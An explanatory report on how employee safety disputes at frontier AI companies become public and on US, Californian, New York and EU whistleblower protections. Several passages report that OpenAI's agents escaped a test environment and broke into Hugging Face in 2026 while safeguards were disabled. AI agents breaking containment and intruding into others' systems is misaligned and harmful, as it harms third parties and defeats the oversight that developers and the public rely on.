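# How employee disputes at AI companies reach the public through lawsuits, regulatory complaints and legislative hearings, and what has been revealed

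## How disputes at AI companies become public, and how strong each kind of evidence is

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now the AI division of SpaceX) train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier AI developers run most of their safety tests in private and largely decide for themselves when a model is fit for release. Outsiders can read the safety report a company publishes with a launch but cannot watch the tests, and the employees who can have usually signed confidentiality agreements. So when staff and management disagree about safety, the public tends to learn of it only if someone resigns publicly, talks to a reporter, complains to an agency, sues or testifies.

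One dispute from 2026 became public through several of these channels. In July a group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The New York Times later reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Twenty House Democrats raised this with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter of 29 October, and complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in its reply to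 an earlier letter (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). On 12 November four nonprofit groups sued five AI developers. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Platkin LLP, 2026) alleges that OpenAI did not discover the Hugging Face attack until days after it happened.

The employees' warning is not quite well established, although it might seem to be supported by a newspaper, a congressional letter and a lawsuit. The lawmakers took it from the newspaper, and the passage on the attack in the nonprofits' lawsuit is about when OpenAI noticed the attack. None of the people behind these accounts spoke under oath. Any emails or meeting notes that could settle the matter belong to OpenAI.

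### What the disputes are about

Hurried or skipped tests are a frequent subject, and so is security. UA.News' *Працівники OpenAI роками попереджали про прогалини в безпеці* relayed an NDTV report, based on five unnamed people, that OpenAI staff had warned management and the board about weak internal security before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Employees with access to the code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI answered that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

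Safety teams also fight for resources. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI had promised his team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said it was "struggling for compute" (Transformer, *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*). Altman conceded at the time that the company had more to do. OpenAI's board had tried to dismiss him earlier, in November 2023, after he allegedly misled its members, and an investigation later concluded that his conduct did not require his removal.

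Some disputes are about how companies treat their critics. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. It told The Wall Street Journal that they had broken its rules on sensitive information, which the three dispute (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). Other disputes have little to do with safety in the narrow sense. Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, accused the company of breaking copyright law when it trained its models (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). OpenAI responds that the training was fair use. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. The company did not respond to Scripps News.

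### The legal vocabulary

A lawsuit opens with a complaint, the document in which a plaintiff (the person or body that sues) sets out what the defendant allegedly did and what the court should order. Its factual claims are allegations until the plaintiff proves them or the defendant admits them. The nonprofits' complaint is typical, with numbered paragraphs, footnotes to The New York Times, the BBC and ABC News, and a request for an injunction (a court order to do something or stop doing it). Defendants often ask the judge to dismiss a case at this stage. The judge then assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a breach of the law, so a ruling that lets the case go ahead is not a finding of fact.

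If the court does not dismiss the case, discovery begins, the pre-trial stage in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions. In a deposition, lawyers question a witness under oath and record the answers for use in court. A subpoena is a legal order to testify or produce documents, and it can be directed at people who are not parties to the case, including former employees. Much of this material stays private because a protective order, which limits who may see what the sides exchange, usually covers whatever a company marks as confidential. People who are not parties can also offer the court information or arguments in an amicus brief, as twelve former OpenAI employees did in April 2025 in Elon Musk's suit against the company.

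A regulatory complaint is an often confidential report of suspected wrongdoing to a government agency. A protected disclosure is a report that an employer cannot legally punish an employee for making. Retaliation is punishing someone for a protected disclosure or for refusing to break the law. A non-disparagement clause is a contract term that forbids a person from criticising the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign one, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

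SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI transparency, protects some employees who report serious dangers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection to current and former employees and contractors nationwide who report AI dangers or security failures. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

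### Five routes, in the order a dispute meets them

The durations below are rough, and single cases stray a long way from them.

| Route | Who starts it | Who can compel answers | Public by default? | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | The employee | Nobody outside the company | No | Days to months, at the company's pace |
| Regulatory complaint | The employee, often with a lawyer | The agency, by subpoena | No | Months to years, often with no public ending |
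| The employee's own lawsuit | The employee | Both sides, through discovery | The complaint, yes; discovery material, mostly no | One to three years to a trial; a settlement can end it at any time |
| Evidence in someone else's lawsuit | A rival, a state, a nonprofit or another party | The parties, through discovery and subpoenas | Trial testimony, yes; depositions, only once a party files or plays them | Often two years or more |
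| Legislative testimony | A committee | The committee, by subpoena | Hearings, yes; private interviews, no | Weeks to months |

An internal report can become valuable evidence in a later lawsuit, though it seems the weakest of these at first because management can ignore it and no outsider hears of it. Lawyers hope to find dated emails to managers in discovery, and an employee who complained only aloud has no such record.

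An employee who files a regulatory complaint gives up control of the case, but the agency can demand more information than any one employee could. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each about incidents in which their AI agents had entered other organisations' systems, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The companies' answers go to the agency, which may never publish them.

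An employee who sues puts the accusation on the public record on the day of filing, unless the employment contract sends disputes to private arbitration. The lawsuit can come months after the dispute. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that Devin Kim sued in June 2026, claiming that xAI had fired him in September 2025 for his safety warnings. xAI did not comment at the time.

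Employees can be subpoenaed to testify in someone else's lawsuit, and a confidentiality agreement does not excuse them. Musk's federal case against OpenAI ran from August 2024 until a jury rejected it in May 2026, a result noted in Știrile ProTV's *xAI, compania lui Elon Musk, acuzată că a concediat ilegal un inginer*. The nonprofits, Florida and a group of eight other states have also sued OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Staff could be called as witnesses in any of these cases.

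Congress can move fastest when it wants to. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI a letter with 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and gave it about three weeks to answer (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). But a letter alone does not compel an answer. Subpoena power generally rests with the majority, and it passes to the Democrats in both chambers on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

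When committees interview witnesses in private, the public has to rely on accounts from people who were in the room. In December 2026 two House committees privately questioned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, about chips reaching China, and questioned the company's general counsel the next day. The inquiry concerned export controls, not an employee dispute, but the procedure is the same. Lawmakers then told reporters that the lawyer had contradicted Huang, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The lawyer may have done so, but that week the public had only the lawmakers' description of the two interviews. Huang's appearance before a Senate committee on 3 December, by contrast, was open to anyone.

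### Resignation essays and leaks

An employee can make a dispute public by publishing an essay, without a lawyer or a legislative committee. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned after three and a half years. Within days of leaving, he published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. According to The Indian Express, he had overseen the reports for 12 launches and helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities.

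He criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and then strengthening its safeguards as problems turn up. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), a radio interview a week later, he said that this had worked well for chatbots but that agents that act in the world need far more rigour and redundancy. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, where one tired mechanic cannot cause a disaster. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him demanding that companies draw on the safety expertise of other fields, and that nobody build significantly more capable systems before science can ensure that those systems choose safely when people are not looking.

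OpenAI replied that it does not let its models outgrow its ability to manage them, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. This barely addresses Robinson's criticism. He knows the process about as well as anyone could, but his central claim is an expert's judgement that OpenAI is failing to take the care he believes is needed, and a spokesperson can answer it with another judgement. Nobody could cross-examine him or make OpenAI produce the records of those 12 launches.

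Leaks have a different weakness, which is that readers who do not know the source cannot ask how the source knows and have to trust that the reporter asked. A leaked document, however, may be very strong evidence if it is genuine.

### A ladder of evidence

From weakest to strongest, the kinds of evidence are:

1. An unsworn claim, such as an essay, a post, an interview or a company's press statement. The speaker risks a defamation suit and not much else in law.
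2. An allegation in a complaint. A lawyer signs it, and a judge can penalise a baseless filing. Against that, the law generally shields court papers from defamation claims, so the step up from an essay is small.
3. A sworn statement, such as a written declaration or sworn testimony at a hearing. A deliberate lie is now perjury. Members of Congress do ask hard questions, but in short turns, and no opposing lawyer takes part.
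4. A sworn statement tested by cross-examination, where a lawyer for the other side has gone looking for holes, often with the witness's own emails to hand.
5. A document written at the time, such as an email, a chat message or a test log. Its writer was usually not preparing for a lawsuit, and memory has had no chance to improve the story.
6. A finding by a court or agency that has weighed the evidence.

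This ranking is by kind of evidence, and a particular item can be stronger or weaker than others of its kind. An email proves that somebody wrote something on a certain date, but the writer may have been wrong. A finding covers only the legal question being decided, so the jurors' rejection of Musk's claims doesn't show that OpenAI's safety work was sound. A settlement usually produces no finding.

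Claims based on direct knowledge are stronger. An engineer who ran a test is a better witness to it than a colleague who heard about it. Money can make a claim more or less credible. Kokotajlo stood to lose a fortune by speaking, while Kim is asking for compensatory and punitive damages, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*. Kim's former employer also had money at stake, since he sued two days before SpaceX's stock market listing. Rivalry calls for similar care. Musk was running a competitor to OpenAI throughout his suit against it. Such stakes don't make a claim false, but they are a reason to want support from somebody who doesn't share them.

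Admissions are more credible than other unsworn statements. OpenAI was not under oath when it acknowledged that it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, but it had little reason to invent that. Sometimes stronger kinds of evidence are missing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced a post in which Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, says that the company gave him its reason orally and put nothing in writing.

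Suppose an engineer at a hypothetical firm, Company A, posts that it released a model after skipping nine of its twenty tests for help with biological weapons. Her post is an unsworn claim. Company A fires her, she sues, and the claim becomes an allegation, though it is no truer than before. She then repeats it in a sworn declaration. At her deposition, the company's lawyer gets her to admit that she never ran the tests and saw the number on a colleague's screen. This weakens her account, even though the kind of evidence has improved. Discovery then turns up the test log, which shows that the company ran eleven tests before release and nine in the week after. It had postponed the nine tests rather than skipped them, which may be nearly as bad. Finally, a jury finds that Company A fired her for complaining. That is a finding of retaliation, and the jury was not asked whether the model was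 dangerous in that first week.

### Main cases, 2024 to December 2026

By September 2026, senators from both parties had begun to press OpenAI, ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Their letters are included here with the other main cases.

| Date | Case | Kind of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI and criticises its priorities | Unsworn claim | Goldman and Kahn |
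| June 2024 | Thirteen current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees publish the "Right to Warn" letter | Unsworn claim | Sayidali and colleagues |
| July 2024 | A whistleblower complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's staff agreements becomes public | Regulatory complaint | Press reports |
| September 2024 | Former AI company employees testify to a Senate subcommittee | Testimony | Senate record |
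| October 2024 | Suchir Balaji accuses OpenAI of breaking copyright law | Unsworn claim | Meyer |
| April 2025 | Twelve former OpenAI employees offer an amicus brief in Musk v. OpenAI | Filing by non-parties | Court record |
| January 2026 | OpenAI fires a safety executive who had objected to a product launch; it cites sexual discrimination, which she denies | Unsworn claims on both sides | Sayidali and colleagues |
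| February 2026 | Zoë Hitzig (OpenAI) and Mrinank Sharma (Anthropic) resign in public | Unsworn claims | Scripps News |
| May 2026 | A jury rejects Musk's suit against OpenAI | Verdict | Știrile ProTV |
| June 2026 | Devin Kim sues xAI and SpaceX | Allegations | Law360 |
| September 2026 | Senators of both parties question OpenAI about Hugging Face | Letters | ABC News |
| 3 October 2026 | David Robinson publishes his essay on OpenAI | Unsworn claim | Mint |
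| 8–9 October 2026 | Three dismissed OpenAI researchers publish a letter; OpenAI defends the dismissals | Unsworn claims on both sides | The Indian Express |
| October 2026 | The FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic | Agency demand for documents | PYMNTS |
| 29 October 2026 | Twenty House Democrats write to OpenAI about the dismissals | Letter | Constantin |
| 12 November 2026 | Four nonprofits sue five AI developers | Allegations | Hindustan Times |
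| 1–3 December 2026 | Nvidia's chief executive answers House committees in private and a Senate committee in public (no employee dispute) | Testimony | KIOS |

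## What employees may disclose under their contracts and whistleblower law

Whistleblower laws override parts of the confidentiality agreements that AI company employees sign, but each law protects only certain people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing to certain recipients. None of the American laws described below protects an employee who goes straight to a journalist.

### Why companies want secrecy

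Contracts at these companies restrict speech in two main ways. A confidentiality agreement covers information such as model designs, unpublished test results and customer data, and it normally still applies after the employee leaves. A non-disparagement clause restricts criticism of the company, even criticism based entirely on public facts. A researcher who signed a broad one could breach it by writing that the company's published safety report was sloppy.

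AI companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in files that can be copied, and a rival who obtained them would have the product without paying to develop it. Some safety records are also hazardous. The log of a test for whether a model will help with biological weapons may contain the dangerous answers the test was checking for, and a memo about a security hole is useful to attackers until the hole is fixed. Staff also have a claim to privacy when a complaint involves their messages or disciplinary files. A company can also argue that an employee who sees only part of a project may misread it, and that a leak can't be undone if the employee turns out to be wrong.

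These reasons apply mainly to publication. They are much weaker as objections to a confidential report to an agency that routinely handles trade secrets. They provide almost no justification for a non-disparagement clause, because a harsh opinion doesn't reveal anything a competitor could copy.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release that contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date. The release also barred them from revealing that the clause existed.

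Equity gave OpenAI its leverage. The company paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which entitle the holder to a share of its profits. The units vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. OpenAI's paperwork allowed it to cancel even the vested units of someone who refused to sign. It could also exclude that person from the occasional sales at which staff turned units into cash, which is nearly as bad because shares in a private company are hard to sell any other way.

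Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign the agreement. This put at risk nearly $2 million of vested equity, which he said was about 85% of his family's net worth. Vox reported on the agreements on 17 May. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that contained the provision and his signature. The signature does not prove that he read the provision, but Todor Markov, a former employee, later accused him in a court declaration of lying about what he knew.

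Within a week of the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the non-disparagement clause unless the promise had been mutual, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

OpenAI did not release anyone from confidentiality. Former employees could now criticize the company, but they still could not publish internal records that might support their criticism. Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms. It said that it was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

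### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo and twelve others published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" on 4 June 2024. Eleven of the signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws were of little use because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

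1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. Companies should set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies should support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that the employees protect trade secrets.
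4. Companies should not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and that staff already had an anonymous integrity hotline. The hotline partly meets the second request, but reports to a company hotline do not reach a regulator. The fourth request is by far the hardest for a company to grant, because it would let an employee decide that the internal process had failed and then publish information the contract keeps confidential. The signatories accepted that employees should use other channels first, and said that public disclosure would be unnecessary if an adequate process existed.

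The letter had no legal force, so an employee whose company ignored it still had to look to statutes.

### Securities law and the False Claims Act

Safety problems at AI companies can fall under the jurisdiction of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of investment markets, because these companies sell shares and tell investors how carefully they manage risk. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to SEC staff, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies too.

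The SEC can penalise a company for the wording of a contract even when the wording silenced nobody (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). Whistleblowers relied on this rule in July 2024 when they complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. The rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, so it doesn't help an employee who fears that a model will help terrorists but has no reason to think that the company misled investors.

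The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders, or certain other kinds of fraud, to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee who suffers retaliation must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days, and can go to federal court if the department has not decided within another 180 days.

By 2010 the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under this law, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company, according to Gitau and colleagues. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries that year, and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that it also protects employees of a public company's contractors. The law covers staff at Google and Meta and, since SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, staff at SpaceX's AI division. It generally does not cover staff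 at a developer with no publicly traded securities.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money. An employee punished for reporting can sue directly in federal court and recover double back pay. Separately, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when their information leads to penalties above $1 million. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that the act's ban on retaliation protects only people who reported to the SEC before the employer punished them. Many employees understandably tell their manager first. If the manager fires them before they report to the SEC, Dodd-Frank doesn't protect them, and at a private company Sarbanes-Oxley probably doesn't either.

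A developer that sells to the government can also be sued under the False Claims Act. The Act lets an insider sue on the government's behalf over fraud and share in the money recovered, according to The Legal 500. A company might face such a suit if it told a federal customer it had run a safety test that it had skipped.

### Trade secrets

An employee who hands over documents can also be sued for theft of trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets in a court filing made under seal, which the public cannot read.

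The immunity is important in practice because it lets an employee show a lawyer the test log and ask whether it reveals anything illegal. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, outside researchers or former colleagues. It applies only under trade-secret law, so a company might still claim breach of contract, although courts are often reluctant to enforce a contract against someone who reported a crime or fraud to the authorities. The employee must also suspect a violation of law, and the signatories complained in 2024 that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

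### California Labor Code section 1102.5

Most frontier developers have large offices in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees in every industry. Employees may report information if they have reasonable cause to believe it reveals a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local regulation. They may report it to a government agency, to someone with authority over them or to a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Employers may not adopt rules that prevent these reports. Employees may also refuse to take part in an illegal act.

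Two later developments strengthened the section. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the section protects a report even when the recipient already knows about the violation, so an employee is protected when complaining to the manager who ordered it. Since 2024, state law has presumed retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut that presumption.

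The section still requires a suspected breach of law. Until recently, an AI company in California that abandoned its own safety policy often broke no law, so an employee who reported it had to find a statute that the company might have violated.

### SB 53

SB 53 changed this on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to capture the largest models. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

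The law's own whistleblower protection applies to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities. It probably excludes contractors, as well as an engineer on the billing system who happens to learn the same facts.

A covered employee can report on either of two grounds. One is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

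- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Sayidali and colleagues consider the threshold too high. An employee who had predicted only the break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have met it, since nobody died and the damage seems to have been far below a billion dollars. The threshold doesn't apply to the other ground, that the developer has violated SB 53 itself. A large developer violates the law if it breaks its published framework or makes a materially false statement about its compliance with that framework, even if nobody is in danger.

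Covered employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The developer cannot enforce a contract that prevents such a report, and must tell covered employees about their rights. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief its officers and directors every quarter, except any director accused in the report. An employee who sues can ask a judge to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can recover legal fees if she wins.

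SB 53 also helps employees its own protection doesn't cover. A company that breaches its framework now violates a state statute, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports such a violation, so the billing engineer has a claim under that older law.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its drafters dropped an earlier section on whistleblowers, so employees have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is broader than any of California's whistleblower protections. It protects current and former employees, and some independent contractors, who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger involves nothing illegal. Workers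 normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions including imminent and serious danger.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and people who work for suppliers. They can report inside the company or directly to an authority. The European Commission's AI Office has run a confidential channel for such reports since November 2025.

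The directive also protects some people who go public. A person qualifies if she reported to an authority and saw no appropriate action within the deadline, generally three months, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. This protection is close to the fourth request of the "Right to Warn" letter. But the directive takes effect through the national laws of member states, and an engineer in San Francisco who works for an American parent company would struggle to use it against her employer.

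### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

New York already protects employees who report dangers, and Senator Grassley's bill would extend that protection to employees of private companies across the United States. Federal civil servants have had it for decades, but private-sector law mostly covers reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. Senator Coons's office (2025) quoted Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who supports the bill and argues that employees have firsthand knowledge of practices that may endanger the public and should not have to fear retaliation.

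The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers reports of an "AI security vulnerability," which is a security failure that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire technology at or beyond the state of the art. It also covers reports of an "AI violation," which is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill applies to many employers besides frontier developers because it defines an employer as anyone in commerce who pays for work, which would include a hospital that uses AI to read scans.

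The bill would protect people who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, any member or committee of Congress, or a superior or colleague with power to act. It would also protect people who testify or help in an official investigation. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the standard as good faith, with no need to prove that the company broke the law. The bill's text is slightly stricter, because the person must *reasonably* believe that the conduct is a violation or vulnerability, so a sincere but far-fetched fear would not be enough.

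Under the bill, someone who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could sue for a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A successful claimant would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the dispute into arbitration first. Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill offers no reward for information.

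Under the bill, an employee must complain to the Labor Department before suing, and the complaint follows the procedure of an aviation safety law that allows only 90 days. The six-year limit given in The Legal 500 applies only to the lawsuit. The bill's limits for the lawsuit are six years from the retaliation or three from the discovery of the relevant facts, with an outer limit of ten. Gitau and colleagues read this as whichever of the first two is later, which makes sense because the outer limit would otherwise be pointless. An employee who relied on the six-year figure and waited a year could lose both the complaint and the lawsuit.

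### The attempt to pass the bill in September 2026

The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in May 2025. Twenty-two groups later wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, so the protections had a second way to become law.

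Grassley then tried to pass the bill in late September by unanimous consent, a procedure in which the Senate approves a bill without a recorded vote unless any senator objects. The Legal 500 reported the failed attempt without naming an objector or giving a reason. The timing was bad. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes senators of both parties blocking one another's requests in the last week before the election campaign, on subjects from children's online safety to fraud enforcement.

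Even if the Senate had passed the bill, it would not have become law that month, because the House had already gone home until after the November elections (McDaniel, 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*). The bill was apparently still pending in early December. If it does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

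### Is the bill too narrow?

The most detailed criticism of the bill comes from people who want it to pass. Gitau and colleagues wrote their analysis for an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers and another that researches AI risk, and propose more than a dozen changes.

They object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which appear in no other federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, and that the company could call almost any response appropriate, however feeble. This somewhat overstates the burden, since the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But the phrase does create a problem for an employee who reports a danger on the day she finds it, because the company has not yet had time to respond inadequately.

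The bill also protects reports of federal violations but not state ones, although California and New York have written most of the American rules on frontier AI safety. An employee who reported that a developer had violated SB 53 would be protected only if the report also revealed a federal violation, a danger or a security vulnerability. Unlike section 1102.5, the bill does not protect an employee who refuses an illegal order.

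Whistleblower protections also do not cover outside testers, who are neither employees nor contractors of the developer. Developers let independent organisations examine models before release, often without paying them, and these testers may notice that a company has published only the favourable results. Gitau and colleagues propose extending protection to anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

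Double back pay under the bill might also fall short of what an employee loses, because courts disagree about whether back pay includes equity that had not yet vested. Self-reported figures put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity, so a senior employee might win and still be millions of dollars worse off. The bill also does not address workers on employer-sponsored visas, who can lose the right to stay in the country if they lose their jobs.

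The critics also want an outright ban on contracts that discourage reporting, modelled on Rule 21F-17. The bill would stop a company from enforcing a gag clause against someone who had made a protected report, but not from writing the clause. The OpenAI episode supports the critics on this point, because the company's agreements kept people quiet even though hardly anyone had tested them in court.

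Their proposal to protect some public disclosures, on terms similar to the EU's, is harder to judge. They concede that it would be unprecedented in the United States. The companies' best argument for secrecy also applies to it, since an employee who misjudged the danger could publish something that helps an attacker. Congress might reasonably pass the bill without it.

### A worked example: the missing test

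Suppose Company B, a private AI developer in San Francisco, has revenue of $2 billion and has publicly promised to test whether every new model can carry out cyberattacks on its own. An engineer on the product team learns that the company released its newest model without the test. Her manager tells her there was no time. She has signed a confidentiality agreement, nobody has been harmed, and she wants to know whom she can tell.

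The answer depends largely on where Company B made its promise. The table compares a promise in the framework that SB 53 requires, a promise in an ordinary blog post, and a case in which the company made no promise and broke no law but the release still looks dangerous.

| Law | Promise in the SB 53 framework | Promise in a blog post | No promise, lawful but dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Yes, for a report to the SEC that investors may have been misled | Same | No |
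| Sarbanes-Oxley | No, Company B is private | No | No |
| Dodd-Frank | Only if she tells the SEC about misled investors before any retaliation | Same | No |
| Trade-secret immunity | Yes, for officials and her lawyer | Probably, if she suspects illegal deception | No |
| California section 1102.5 | Yes | Perhaps, if she suspects illegal deception | No |
| SB 53 | Not for her; yes for a colleague on the safety team | Only for the colleague, and only if the danger is catastrophic | Same |
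| New York section 740, if she works there | Yes | Yes, if she reasonably sees a serious danger or a violation | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| EU directive, if she works there | Yes, if the missing test may breach the AI Act | Same | Probably not |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if enacted | Yes, for a danger badly handled or a federal violation; a breach of SB 53 alone is not enough | Same, without SB 53 | Yes, if she reasonably believes the company handled the danger badly |

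In the first case, she is well protected even though she isn't a covered employee under SB 53. She can email her manager that the release appears to violate the company's framework and therefore state law, and section 1102.5 protects the email even though he already knows. She can tell the attorney general the same thing. If Company B fires her the following month, California law presumes that her report was the reason.

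The blog post is a harder case. No law required the test, so skipping it was legal in itself. But federal and California law forbid companies to deceive customers, and a company that advertises a test and then skips it may have broken those laws. She would be wise to see a lawyer before she writes anything, because an email that only calls the release irresponsible gives a court less evidence that she was reporting a violation than one that says the company misled its customers.

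In the last case, California law gives the employee almost no protection, even though she may have found the greatest danger of the three. Her colleague on the safety team can report it under SB 53 if he reasonably believes that it could kill dozens of people or do a billion dollars of damage. New York law would protect a product engineer in Company B's New York office who reported a smaller danger, as long as she told the company or a public body rather than a newspaper.

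## Complaints to regulators

An employee who takes a concern to a government agency usually hears very little afterwards. The agency may not tell her if it opens an inquiry, and it may close the inquiry without telling anyone.

### After the report arrives

The SEC has the most formal procedure. Whistleblowers file a tip online or on a paper form and declare, under penalty of perjury, that the information is true to the best of their knowledge. Those who want to stay anonymous and still qualify for a reward must file through a lawyer. Hardly anyone outside the SEC will read the tip. The SEC received about 25,000 whistleblower tips in the year to September 2024, more than half of them from two people, and granted awards to 47 people that year.

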